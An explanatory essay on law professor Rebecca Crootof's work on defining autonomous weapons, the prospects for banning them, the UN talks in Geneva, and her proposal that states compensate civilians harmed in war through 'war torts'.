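# Rebecca Crootof on war torts and accountability for autonomous weapons

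## Crootof, the law of war and the definition of an autonomous weapon

Rebecca Crootof is a law professor at the University of Richmond, in Virginia, who writes on torts, international law and new technology. She earned her PhD in law at Yale, in the first class to receive that degree in the United States, with a dissertation on how technology changes international law. She directed the Information Society Project, a research centre at Yale Law School, from 2016 to 2019 and has taught at Richmond since then, according to the University of Richmond School of Law's *Rebecca Crootof* page. Her most distinctive proposal is that states should pay the victims of their autonomous weapons under a new body of law she calls "war torts".

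Autonomous weapons are, roughly, weapons that find and attack targets without a person choosing each one. In December 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a complete ban on them, and in 2013 a coalition of organisations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By May 2014 delegates from more than eighty states were meeting in Geneva to discuss them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. The debate had stalled over which weapons it covered and what law could realistically do about them, and Crootof's early articles addressed both questions.

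### The law behind the argument

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties may fight. Its rule of distinction requires them to attack only combatants, military objects, and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Judges assess proportionality by what a reasonably well-informed person in the commander's position would have expected at the time, so an attack that kills civilians can still be lawful.

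Not every unlawful attack is a crime. A war crime is a serious violation for which an individual is criminally liable, and Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, stresses that this liability requires a "willful" act. Lawyers usually take "willful" to mean intentional or reckless, so ordinary negligence is not enough.

Under the separate law of state responsibility, a state that breaches an international obligation, for instance through its armed forces, must repair the injury, which can include paying compensation. This requires a breach, but no individual has to be guilty.

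Tort law comes from national legal systems. A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim a remedy, usually money. Under negligence, the defendant pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care, as when an inattentive driver hits a pedestrian. Under strict liability, the defendant pays however careful it was. Many legal systems apply this rule to companies that blast with explosives. If a machine fails and nobody has been careless, the victim bears the loss under negligence, but whoever chose to run the machine bears it under strict liability.

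### The definition and its test cases

In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, Crootof (2015) complained that engineers, philosophers and diplomats each meant something different by autonomy. She argued that the question for a weapons treaty is whether a human must take some positive step before the weapon uses lethal force against a specific target. She therefore defined an autonomous weapon system as "a weapon system that, based on conclusions derived from ..."

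For Crootof, the term "weapon system" includes non-lethal weapons and pure software as well as armed robots. She counts Stuxnet, the computer worm that apparently led Iran to replace about 1,000 uranium centrifuges, as a software weapon system.

The clause about conclusions separates autonomous weapons from automated ones, which only react to a trigger. An ordinary landmine explodes whether a child or a tank presses on it. A mine that processed its sensor data to determine which was there, and exploded or not depending on the result, would be autonomous. Crootof concedes that this distinction can look arbitrary, since the second mine is an elaborate version of the first, and that this might be a reason to remove the clause. She keeps it because she thinks some minimal analysis by the machine makes a relevant difference.

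The words "capable of" in Crootof's definition mean that a weapon is classified by what it can do, however its owner uses it. Crootof illustrates this with the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. In one mode the owner picks the dirty patch, and in another the robot assesses the room and covers it by itself. Someone who only uses the first mode still owns an autonomous robot. Similarly, a sentry gun that always waits for a soldier's approval is still an autonomous weapon if a change of setting would let it fire alone, and how an army uses it is a matter for regulation.

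The last clause distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which may track, rank or home in on targets by themselves but cannot both select and engage a target until a person acts. Having the power to veto does not count as acting. Neither does telling the weapon what sort of thing to attack, because that leaves the selection of the target to the weapon.

| Weapon | How it reaches a target | Class |
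|---|---|---|
| Ordinary landmine | Pressure or a tripwire sets it off | Automated |
| Remotely piloted drone | A human operator decides what to attack | Semi-autonomous |
| Phalanx, a US naval gun against missiles and low aircraft | It judges whether an object is approaching, could hit the ship and is flying within a certain speed range, then fires; the crew can override it | Autonomous |
| Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition | It searches for radars that fit its program and destroys them; the person who launches it does not know which ones | Autonomous |
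| PMK-2, a sea mine in Russian and Chinese service | A passing ship activates it, and it releases a torpedo at a target unknown to whoever laid it | Autonomous |

Iron Dome, Israel's rocket defence, is harder to classify. It recommends a response, which an operator has seconds to approve. Because a person acts, the system is semi-autonomous if the test is read literally. Crootof doubts that such quick approval, from someone inclined to trust the computer, is a real decision. She therefore adds that a weapon is effectively autonomous unless the operator has enough time to assess the target, its military significance and the likely incidental harm. Her chart of weapon types lists Iron Dome as autonomous. The classification now depends partly on the circumstances of use, although a definition based on what a weapon is "capable of" should not depend on them.

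The US Defense Department's definition is close to Crootof's. Its 2012 directive covered weapons that, after activation, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator"; Hammerton's *LAWS Need Laws* quotes the wording as "an operator" instead. Crootof praises this definition for tying autonomy to target selection and to capability, but she objects to the directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons. That category includes some homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch, on the ground that human procedures make it likely that they will meet only the intended targets. She thinks this blurs the boundary between the categories, since every autonomous weapon works within limits that people set. Britain's definition at the time was too narrow. It required human-level understanding of a situation, so Britain's policy against autonomous weapons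 ruled out almost nothing that anyone could build.

Crootof's definition covers defensive systems that navies have run for decades and that few people had in mind when they spoke of killer robots, which is an obvious objection to it. Human Rights Watch and its Harvard partners preferred to call many such weapons "automatic", and in 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* still maintained that fully autonomous weapons "do not exist yet". Crootof replies that a Phalanx in its autonomous mode selects and engages targets without a human decision, which is exactly what the critics fear, and that whether it shoots at missiles or at people depends on how it is used. Heller (2023) also treats the Phalanx as a long-standing autonomous weapon.

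The definition matters legally because if autonomous weapons are already in service and states use them lawfully, the class cannot be unlawful by nature. A weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may still comply with the rule of distinction where there are no civilians, or if, like the Harpy, it detects only radars. Commanders can manage proportionality when the time between launch and strike is short enough for them to foresee what the weapon may encounter. Crootof thought they could not do so on long missions or in unknown terrain, and she concluded in 2015 that such deployments would be unlawful.

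The argument works against the claim that all autonomous weapons are illegal. It is weaker against campaigners who object only to weapons that target people, because the absence of protest over a gun that shoots down missiles is poor evidence about the legality of such weapons. Crootof grants that opponents of anti-personnel systems have a stronger case because of the problem of telling an active fighter from a wounded one, who is no longer a lawful target.

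### Weapon, combatant, child or animal

If existing law already covers these systems, it matters which part applies. Lawyers usually handle a new technology by comparing it to an old one, and Crootof's 2018 article examines four possible analogies.

If an autonomous system is treated as a weapon, the law focuses on its design. A weapon is unlawful if it causes unnecessary suffering, cannot be aimed at a military objective or controlled in its effects, is meant or likely to do severe and lasting environmental damage, or is specifically prohibited. States must review new weapons against these standards before fielding them. Crootof thinks current autonomous systems meet the standards, partly because armies use them in predictable surroundings or under human control. But the review assumes that a weapon will keep behaving as it did when it was approved. A system that learns in the field may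 change after approval, and a land robot may encounter surroundings in which nobody tested it. The weapon analogy also leaves a gap in accountability. If the system unexpectedly destroys a hospital, the person who deployed it neither intended nor recklessly risked the result, so there is no war crime, and the victims will probably go without compensation.

If treated as a combatant, the system would come under law that regulates behaviour through training and punishment. A combatant must be able to tell lawful from unlawful targets, and Crootof judged that autonomous systems could not, so deployment that is lawful under the first analogy becomes unlawful under the second. Soldiers' training assumes common sense and some basic morality, which code and data do not supply. Punishing a machine is pointless, and she considers it unjust to convict commanders for the acts of a machine that they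 can neither predict nor punish.

Like autonomous weapons, child soldiers can act on their own without the guilty mind that a war crime requires. But the law bans child soldiers to protect children, and that reason does not apply to robots. Crootof wrote in Just Security in 2016 that animals may be the best analogy. In the Second World War, armies trained dogs to carry explosives under tanks. The dogs acted independently, training could shape their behavior, and they could not commit crimes. However, there is hardly any law on animal combatants to borrow.

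All four comparisons also suggest a single body on a battlefield, while an autonomous system may be malware or a network of sensors and launchers. And they let people choose whichever comparison suits their argument. Supporters of a ban speak of combatants when they argue that robots cannot obey the law or answer for breaking it, and of weapons when they argue that states can ban them as they have banned others. Sceptics switch too, and Crootof admits in a footnote that she did so herself in 2015. She still accepts some use of analogy, since ordinary weapons law handles most present systems well enough. Where it fails, above all on review and accountability, she wants new rules to supplement it.

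### Why Crootof expects a ban to fail

Those new rules could take the form of a prohibition. To judge its chances, Crootof went through earlier attempts, from crossbows and submarines to landmines and chemical weapons, and drew out eight traits that make a ban more likely to succeed:

1. The weapon causes superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.
2. It is inherently indiscriminate.
3. It is militarily ineffective.
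4. States can reach the same military objective by other means.
5. The prohibition is clear and narrow.
6. Earlier rules already cover the weapon or a similar one.
7. The public is concerned and civil society is engaged.
8. Enough states are committed, including those that matter most.

Crootof found only the seventh of these traits in autonomous weapons. A bullet fired by a robot wounds like any other, and some of the systems can be used with discrimination, so the first two traits don't support a ban. The third and fourth count against one, because some autonomous weapons react faster than any human could and nothing else does their job. A clear prohibition is also hard to write, because a treaty with a high threshold of autonomy would ban no real weapons, while a low threshold would cover weapons that states rely on and will refuse to give up. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a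 violation, since the difference between a supervised and an unsupervised gun may be a setting in its software.

Crootof assigns no weights to the traits and admits that the list simplifies. Chemical weapons, for example, had proven military uses, yet the ban on them is among the more effective ones. The list can therefore help estimate how likely a ban is to succeed, but no one could have used it to predict the exceptions.

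Campaigners often cited as a counterexample the 1995 protocol that bans lasers designed to blind permanently. States adopted it before anyone had used such lasers in combat, and no party has broken it. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, published in November, Crootof (2015) argued that the ban succeeded because so little was at stake. Governments understood what the lasers did. They could still use lasers for aiming, even if these incidentally blinded someone, and temporary "dazzlers" often served the same purpose as the banned weapons. The protocol therefore forbids blinding an enemy with a laser but allows killing him with one, which she calls "morally bizarre" but explicable. States would have to give up more to ban autonomous weapons.

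Human Rights Watch's report had already acknowledged that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomous weapons are a broad class that might. It concluded that this difference makes a preemptive ban "even more pressing". That conclusion addresses the need for a ban, but Crootof's argument was about whether states would be willing to adopt one, and they could be less willing even when the need is greater.

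Crootof instead proposes a framework convention, a general treaty that sets definitions and guiding principles, to which states add protocols on particular subjects as they reach agreement. One protocol might cover design, for example by requiring a weapon to shut down unless an operator renews consent at intervals. Another might confine some systems to fixed positions, or to areas such as the deep sea. A protocol on accountability would at the least restate that states are responsible for what their autonomous weapons do. The framework could also define principles such as "meaningful human control", whose content states still dispute. Crootof accepts that the parent treaty would have little force and might only postpone the hard questions. She prefers this approach to a single comprehensive treaty because separate protocols are easier to amend and detailed rules on a young technology soon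 go out of date.

She returned to that last danger in *Jurisprudential Space Junk* (2019), a book chapter on treaties and new technology, where she warned that technological change can make treaties useless. This happened to the early rules on bombing from the air. States were fairly willing to ban bombardment from balloons, but lost interest once they had aeroplanes.

### The forecast and the Geneva talks

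Crootof did not expect states to move straight to a convention, so in 2015 she backed the campaigners' suggestion of an expert group within the CCW as a second-best course. The member states then set one up. Her later comments on the debate include *An Opportunity to Change the Conversation on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2017) and *Changing the Conversation* (2021). The second concerned the International Committee of the Red Cross, which in May 2021 called for new binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Judged by the eight traits, this proposal had a better chance than a ban on the whole class, because its prohibitions were narrower and did not cover systems like the Phalanx.

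Support for binding law then grew. In May 2014 only a handful of states had asked for a ban. When the expert group ended three years of work in September 2026, a record number of states favoured negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), although the group's final report was much weaker than campaigners had hoped. States also made progress on the agreed definition that Crootof had found lacking in 2015. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a text describing these weapons. The usual description is now close to Crootof's. The peace research institute SIPRI gives it as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

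On 21 November 2026, the conference in Geneva gave itself two more years to "elaborate" a possible accord, without deciding whether it would be binding. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that about 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that advocacy groups blamed the obstruction largely on Russia, which, like the United States, wants fewer limits on developing such weapons. The UN's disarmament chief spoke of a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate".

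Crootof's forecast has held so far. There is no ban, civil society has stayed engaged, and the states that build the weapons are the ones withholding support. But the framework convention she preferred does not exist either, eleven years after she proposed it, and the governments she expected to refuse a ban have also resisted binding regulation. Her eighth trait, the commitment of the states that matter, seems to determine whether either a ban or a convention succeeds.

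The CCW is also an unusually severe test, because it works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Crootof noted in 2015 that willing states could leave the forum and write their own treaty, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. The 100 or so governments that want binding rules could do that now. By her standard, a ban that the states making and using the weapon did not join could hardly count as a success, though she recognised that such a treaty may still stigmatise the weapon. In 2014 the United States, which had never joined the landmine treaty, promised to stop producing and acquiring the mines that treaty prohibits. The Trump administration dropped that policy in 2020.

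## The accountability gap and the 2016 proposal for state liability

As long as the states that build autonomous weapons stay outside any ban, the weapons will remain in service and may eventually kill the wrong people. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) asked who would be accountable for such deaths. One of her examples is a torpedo-armed patrol system that moves within a preset area of sea and attacks whatever it identifies as an enemy warship. It sinks a cruise ship and kills everyone aboard, though nobody intended this or knowingly took the risk of it. Crootof argues that no person would be criminally liable for these deaths under present law, that no person should be, and that the state which fielded the weapon should pay.

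### Why nobody is guilty

Crootof starts from the premise that complex weapons will eventually have accidents, some of which will seriously violate international humanitarian law. A war crime requires a willful act, and in some of these cases nobody will have acted willfully, so nobody will have committed a war crime, however many people died.

Crootof bases her claim about accidents on "normal accident" theory, according to which complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another will inevitably have accidents, given enough time. A weapon's software may run to millions of lines, and no one on the team that wrote it knows the whole program. If it uses neural networks, even its designers may be unable to explain afterwards why it did something. Communication between people and machines can also fail. In 2009 the crew of Air France Flight 447 could have recovered from a stall, but the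 alarm was silent while the stall was outside its range and sounded whenever the pilot took the right step. All 228 people on board died. In war, an enemy will also be trying to deceive or hack the machine.

The theory supports the claim that a serious accident will happen eventually, but it gives no rate. If each mission carries a 1% risk of a serious accident, the chance of at least one in 100 missions is about 63%. If the risk is one in a million, the chance is about 0.01%. Crootof's legal argument requires only one such accident, but its urgency depends on the risk per mission, which she does not estimate.

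Crootof sets aside what she calls the easy cases. Someone who programs a weapon to massacre civilians is a war criminal, and so is someone who recklessly sends into a city a weapon that cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets. A commander who learns that a weapon is about to commit a war crime and does nothing is also liable. At the International Criminal Court, however, the person who acted recklessly might escape liability, because the court's statute requires "intent and knowledge". Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, reads the court's decision in the Katanga case as confirming that recklessness is not enough.

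There is one established way to convict commanders for crimes they neither committed nor ordered. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is liable if she has effective control over a subordinate, knows or has reason to know of the subordinate's crimes, and fails to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Courts often apply a standard close to gross negligence here, so the doctrine looks promising for the cruise ship. Crootof finds that it fails on each element:

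- **An underlying crime.** The subordinate must have committed a chargeable offence. A machine has no guilty mind, so there was no crime for the commander to prevent.
- **Effective control.** The commander must really be able to prevent and punish. Nobody can punish a torpedo system, and nobody can call off an attack that is over before a person can react.
- **Knowledge.** The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information "sufficiently alarming to justify further inquiry". The bare fact that the weapon can act unpredictably does not suffice, since commanders also know that any human soldier might commit a crime.

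*Mind the Gap* (2015), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's law clinic, analyzes command responsibility in much the same way. It also raises the practical question of whether one robot's failure puts commanders on notice about that robot only or about every robot with the same software.

The answer affects the size of the gap. Once a patrol system has sunk one cruise ship, a commander who sends out the same model unchanged may well be reckless, and is then easier to hold responsible. The gap is therefore widest for the first accident of its kind. But Human Rights Watch points out that a human soldier who commits a crime is answerable even if the commander had no warning, whereas nobody is answerable for what a machine does. Keeping a person in control does not guarantee accountability either, because a well-informed operator of a well-tested weapon may have done nothing willful.

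### The case against a crime of negligence

Several writers have proposed closing the gap by adapting command responsibility to autonomous weapons. Crootof thinks these proposals all amount to a crime of negligence, under which a commander who carelessly deploys a weapon would be guilty if it then violated the law. She counts among them the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn's "procurement responsibility", which would hold the officials who acquire a weapon responsible for objectively foreseeable failures in the process of reviewing and validating it.

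Such a crime has precedents. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence because he had passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill wounded enemies. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for negligent war crimes.

Crootof's objection of principle comes from the law professor John Coffee, who wrote that "tort law prices, while criminal law prohibits". Under a negligence rule, people must take precautions until the burden of more care would exceed the harm it prevents. A driver must watch the road but need not drive everywhere at walking pace. The rule therefore allows for some accidents, whereas under criminal law no number of massacres is acceptable.

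Crootof also expects bad effects if negligence can amount to a war crime. Killing is lawful in war, and fatal accidents are common. American records of compensation claims from Iraq and Afghanistan include checkpoint shootings, vehicle crashes and stray warning shots. If negligence were enough, she writes, "every commander would be a war criminal". Prosecutors would then choose their defendants for political reasons or bring no cases at all, and the stigma of a war crime would fade. The rule would also be hard to confine to autonomous weapons, because a careless strike with an ordinary missile can be just as deadly.

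The prediction about commanders seems exaggerated. Crootof notes that American military law already punishes soldiers for culpably negligent killing, and a war crime limited to gross negligence would not reach every commander. A better objection is that a negligence crime would not cover the case she is worried about. If the programmers, testers and commander of the patrol system all took reasonable care, none of them was negligent, and convicting one of them would punish a person for something only the machine did. Corn's proposal would hold careless buyers responsible, which may be worth doing, but it would not apply to anyone in this case.

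The same limit applies to proposals that stay closer to existing criminal law. Jens David Ohlin, another legal scholar, suggested graded offences, so that a reckless commander would be guilty of a lesser crime than one who meant to kill civilians. Crootof accepts that this would avoid the unfairness of treating the two alike. According to Zamani, Paola Gaeta would treat the weapon as an "unwitting intermediary" through which a person commits the crime, provided that the person had enough control and foresaw the likely outcome. Both ideas could help prosecutors in the easy cases, but neither covers the hard case, in which no one was reckless or foresaw the outcome.

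### A ban, or no gap at all

Others conclude from the gap that armies should not use autonomous weapons. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, for example, argued in 2007 that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what such a weapon does. Crootof agrees that nobody can fairly be held criminally responsible, but she does not think this rules out using the weapons, because the legality of a weapon has never depended on whether an individual could be punished for its effects.

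Human Rights Watch also concludes from this gap that autonomous weapons should be banned. It grants that the state using the weapon could fairly easily be held responsible, but it wants individuals held accountable, both to deter others and to show victims that someone has been condemned for wronging them. It rejects a no-fault scheme, in which victims would have to prove only that they were harmed, mainly on the ground that compensation is different from accountability. It also cannot imagine many governments accepting such a scheme, and doubts that the weapons have enough social value to justify one.

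The doubt about governments applies equally to a ban. The last point is more serious, because compensation does not express condemnation. But in the hard case nobody deserves condemnation, and if the states using the weapon refused to join a ban, the families would get neither a conviction nor compensation.

Heller denies that autonomous weapons create a special accountability gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank commits no crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. On this view, the accountability gap for machines is an objection only if it is larger than the gap that already exists for soldiers, and it could be smaller if machines misidentify fewer targets. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, adds that the state must show that its weapon would comply with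 the law at least as well as soldiers would in the same kind of combat. He thinks autonomous weapons may soon pass this test in the air and at sea, where Crootof set her cruise ship example.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that an accountability gap should not be accepted just because one already exists. She also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine errors, because good statistics on human targeting errors are lacking and armies mostly plan to use people and machines together, which makes their errors hard to separate. Bo would rethink the requirements of criminal responsibility, with more attention to failures of supervision and to which risks were foreseeable. When she wrote, no court had tried a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon.

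Heller's comparison weakens the claim that these weapons are uniquely unaccountable. It does little to weaken the case for compensation, because the families of people killed by a soldier's honest mistake may also go uncompensated, and that could be a reason to compensate them as well as the families of people killed by autonomous weapons. Crootof raised this possibility at the end of the 2016 article but left it for later work, where she extended the term "war torts" to harm from lawful acts.

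### What the state would owe

In 2016 Crootof defined war torts more narrowly, as "serious violations of international humanitarian law that give rise to state responsibility". One event can be both a war crime and a war tort. After the American Civil War the Union hanged Henry Wirz, the captain in charge of a Confederate prison camp, for mistreating and killing prisoners. Wirz blamed short rations and overcrowding, which he said he could not control. If that was the whole truth, she argues, the Confederacy owed reparations and Wirz should not have been labeled a criminal. If he also took pleasure in torturing prisoners, he deserved punishment and the Confederacy was still responsible for the camp.

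The first step in holding a state liable for an autonomous weapon is attribution, which means treating the weapon's conduct as the conduct of the state that fielded it. States already answer for what their armed forces do, so Crootof thinks it makes no difference to attribution whether lawyers compare the weapon to a missile or to a soldier. She prefers suits against states to suits against individuals because states can afford to pay and because they decide how the weapons are designed and used.

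The second step is strict liability. Under a negligence rule, victims would have to show which of an opaque machine's designers, programmers, manufacturers or users failed to take care, and that this failure caused the harm. Crootof considers that nearly impossible. Tort law also tends to impose strict liability on activities that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out, and using a machine that is designed to kill and may pick the wrong target fits that description. Since the state would pay even for accidents caused by hackers, it would have a reason to improve security or field fewer weapons. Its only defence would be to prove contributory negligence, meaning that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

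Victims also need somewhere to sue. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved consent, and in 2016 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its jurisdiction in general. China, France, Russia and the United States did not. Crootof therefore suggests a special tribunal for this kind of claim alone, which governments might find less threatening. Because states often have political reasons not to sue each other, and individuals rarely have the means, officials called "International Representative Plaintiffs" would bring cases for the victims, much as prosecutors bring criminal cases. A country could instead open its own courts to such claims, but she thinks this would cause too much diplomatic conflict.

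### Iran Air Flight 655

Governments would probably not agree to any of this, and Crootof's main evidence is an accident from 1988. The USS *Vincennes*, an American warship with the new Aegis combat system, had pursued Iranian gunboats into Iran's territorial waters after the gunboats fired on it. On 3 July, Aegis mislabelled a passenger jet, Iran Air Flight 655, as an F-14 fighter. The crew authorised the system to fire, and all 290 people on board died, including 66 children.

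The crew had data suggesting that the plane was no threat. Heller notes that Aegis showed it climbing and that the operators ignored this. He cites this as a case of people trusting a machine too little. The system was also in a semi-autonomous mode, in which people decided whether to fire. The disaster was therefore a joint failure of crew and machine, and it cannot show what happens when a weapon chooses a target alone.

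Human Rights Watch reports that American courts afterwards held that sovereign immunity protected the government from suits by the victims' heirs because the case concerned combat, and that the weapon's manufacturer was immune for the same reason. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The United States disputed the court's jurisdiction but agreed in 1996 to pay the families $61.8 million. It never admitted fault, and the Navy did not publicly punish anyone.

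Washington had offered compensation shortly after the attack, while Iran was calling it a "massacre". Crootof infers that states may be less reluctant to pay than to accept moral blame. A separate category of war torts would let them pay without accepting blame. She also cites about $32 million in voluntary payments that the United States made to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007.

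All of this is evidence that a government will pay when it controls the decision and the amount. Strict liability before an independent tribunal would remove that control, so the payments could equally mean that states prefer the present arrangement. Crootof also argues that refusing such liability would be risky. After a catastrophe the public will demand that somebody answer for it, and if no tort regime exists, courts may stretch criminal law to hold someone responsible, much as the victors did at Nuremberg. That could worry a government whose officers might face trial abroad, but it is a weaker threat to a powerful state that can keep its officers out of foreign courts.

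### Would a price change what states do?

In an invented example, a state plans 100 patrols by autonomous aircraft. Each patrol is worth $150,000 to the state and carries a 1% risk of an accident that does $20 million of harm, even though everyone takes reasonable care. The expected harm is 1% of $20 million, or $200,000 a patrol.

| Expected result per patrol | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
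| Military value to the state | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Compensation the state pays | $0 | $200,000 |
| Net result for the state | $150,000 gain | $50,000 loss |
| Loss left with the victims | $200,000 | $0 |

Each patrol does more harm than good. Under negligence, the state still flies all 100 because it has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. It gains $15 million, while the victims' expected loss is $20 million. Under strict liability, it has reason not to fly unless it can bring the risk below 0.75% or the mission is worth more than $200,000. This is why Crootof, following economists of tort law, says that strict liability affects how often people do dangerous things as well as how carefully they do them.

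The calculation assumes that a state reacts to costs as a firm does. Damages reduce a firm's profit, and its managers have to answer to the owners. A government pays with taxes, and the officers who order the patrols may never see the bill. The government also decides what a patrol is worth, and in wartime it can put almost any value on a mission that spares its own soldiers. Low awards would weaken the deterrent effect further. If the tribunal valued the same accident at $10 million, the expected damages would fall to $100,000 and the patrols would go ahead.

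The state would probably respond more if the money came out of the defence budget and the judgments were public. The deterrent effect is the least certain part of the proposal, but the case for compensation does not depend on it, because victims would receive the money even if the state did not change its conduct.

### When the machine breaks no rule

Another problem is that the 2016 proposal defines a war tort as a violation of international humanitarian law, and an autonomous weapon can kill civilians without any such violation. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the rule of distinction, which forbids making civilians "the object of attack" and attacking indiscriminately. If a well-tested patrol system mistakes a cruise ship for a destroyer in waters where its commander had no reason to expect civilians, it is not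 clear that anyone has broken either prohibition.

Crootof writes that holding states accountable "requires only clarifying the applicability of existing law". But state responsibility requires a breach as well as attribution of the act to the state, as she acknowledges in a footnote. Her main argument moves directly from attribution to the duty to pay because she defines the hard case as one in which the weapon's action is a serious violation.

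That assumption can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a state breaches the rule of distinction whenever its weapon strikes civilians by mistake, however careful everyone was. Liability is then already strict, and the law would only need to be clarified. But states would also be liable for every honest mistake by a human soldier, and would owe far more than Crootof's limited test case suggests. On the second reading, a reasonable mistake is not a breach. Strict liability for it would then be a new obligation, which states would have to accept by treaty or through a change in customary law.

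Crootof's reasons for strict liability fit the second reading better, since tort law usually applies strict liability to dangerous but lawful activities. The hypothetical patrols are dangerous but lawful. The state took reasonable care on every flight, so if a reasonable mistake is not a breach, the $20 million accident is not a war tort under the 2016 definition and the victims have no claim.

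## From autonomous weapons to all civilian harm, cyber operations and connected devices

In a second article, *War Torts* (NYU Law Review, October 2022), Crootof dropped the requirement of a violation. She argued that the law of war has a "built-in accountability gap". Nobody has to compensate civilians harmed by a lawful attack, whatever the weapon and however many people it kills. She proposed that states pay for "both lawful and unlawful acts in armed conflict that cause civilian harm."

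Under the 2016 definition, a war tort had to be a serious violation of international humanitarian law for which a state was responsible. The 2022 definition no longer requires a violation or seriousness, but it does require harm to civilians. Suppose an aircraft bombs an ammunition depot and kills a family of four living next door. The commander knew the family was there and reasonably judged that their deaths would not be excessive compared with the value of the depot. The family's relatives would have a claim under the 2022 definition but not under the 2016 one, because nobody committed a war crime and the state breached no obligation.

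| Event | 2016 definition | 2022 definition |
|---|---|---|
| A proportionate strike on a depot kills the family next door | Not a war tort | War tort |
| A well-tested autonomous weapon reasonably mistakes a cruise ship for a destroyer | War tort only if a reasonable mistake is a breach | War tort |
| A commander deliberately shells a village | War tort and war crime | War tort and war crime |
| A prison camp starves captured soldiers | War tort | Not a war tort, because the victims are not civilians |

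The prison camp was Crootof's own example in 2016. Read literally, the new definition leaves such prisoners to the older law of state responsibility.

Under the wider definition, no tribunal would have to decide whether Iron Dome is autonomous, or whether a machine's reasonable mistake counts as a breach. Heller's point that soldiers also make fatal mistakes is no longer an objection, because the state would owe the families the same whether a soldier or a machine made the mistake. But the proposal now applies to every bomb and shell that harms a civilian, so it would burden states far more than liability for a small class of new weapons.

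### Why victims rarely receive anything now

Even unlawful attacks seldom lead to payments to the people they injure. Crootof (2022) explains why in *The Case for War Torts*, a short essay for the website Lawfare. Under the law of state responsibility, one government claims compensation from another. The injured people's government may choose not to claim, or it may give up its citizens' claims in a peace treaty. If it does receive money, it does not have to pass any of it on to them.

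Criminal courts do little better at compensating victims. By late 2022 the International Criminal Court had ordered reparations in three cases, and only one order, against Ahmad Al Mahdi, required individual compensation. Payments in that case had reached 740 people. Al Mahdi could not afford them, so a trust fund that depends largely on voluntary contributions paid instead.

Civilians harmed by a lawful attack have nobody to claim compensation from. Crootof notes that the legal review of new weapons sets no safety standard. States must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians, but according to the US military's manual on the law of war, "mere poor military judgment" does not by itself violate that duty.

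### The parts of a claim

In 2016 Crootof recommended strict liability, a special tribunal and official plaintiffs. She later became more cautious about details, because each choice involves political trade-offs. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) sets out the choices involved in building such a system: the forum, the parties, the harm, the standards of liability and causation, the defences and the remedies.

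The defendants would be states, which have money and are well placed to prevent the harm. In *Frameworks for Accountability*, a 2023 note in the Virginia Journal of International Law Online, the tort scholar Haim Abraham says the 2022 article left open whether the claim belongs to the victims or to their government. Abraham objects that if only governments can sue, politics will again decide which claims go forward. Crootof herself criticized state responsibility partly for this reason.

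Some victims do not know which state to sue. The Intercept (2021) interviewed Rua Moataz Khadr, whose four-year-old son Ibrahim died when a bomb hit the house they were in during the battle for Mosul, Iraq. She does not know whether the aircraft was American, British or Dutch. A tribunal that required proof against one state would have to dismiss her claim. Coalition members could instead be jointly liable and divide the compensation, although some would then pay for strikes they did not carry out.

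The choice of forum could also help a victim. A tribunal hears both sides and can establish what happened, while a claims commission works more like an insurer and can accept weaker evidence. Crootof suggests that one institution could offer both, so that a victim could choose between a quick, fairly certain payment and a suit against a particular state. National courts could also hear claims first, with the international body taking over only where they failed to do so effectively. The International Criminal Court already defers to national prosecutors in a similar way.

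The threshold of harm determines how many claims there will be. If a broken window is enough, one air campaign could produce hundreds of thousands of claims. If only death and serious injury count, a farmer who loses a herd would receive no compensation.

The standard of liability matters most for the relatives of the family beside the depot. The state would pay them under strict liability, but probably not under a reasonable-care standard, because the commander weighed the deaths properly and the crew carried out the attack with care. Abraham reports that Crootof's 2022 article presented strict liability as better for claimants and reasonable care as better for defendants, without choosing between them. But defining war torts to include lawful acts achieves much less under a reasonable-care standard. Crootof writes that humanitarian law excuses only reasonable mistakes, so a careless mistake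 may already be a breach, and the main gain would then be that individuals could claim for it.

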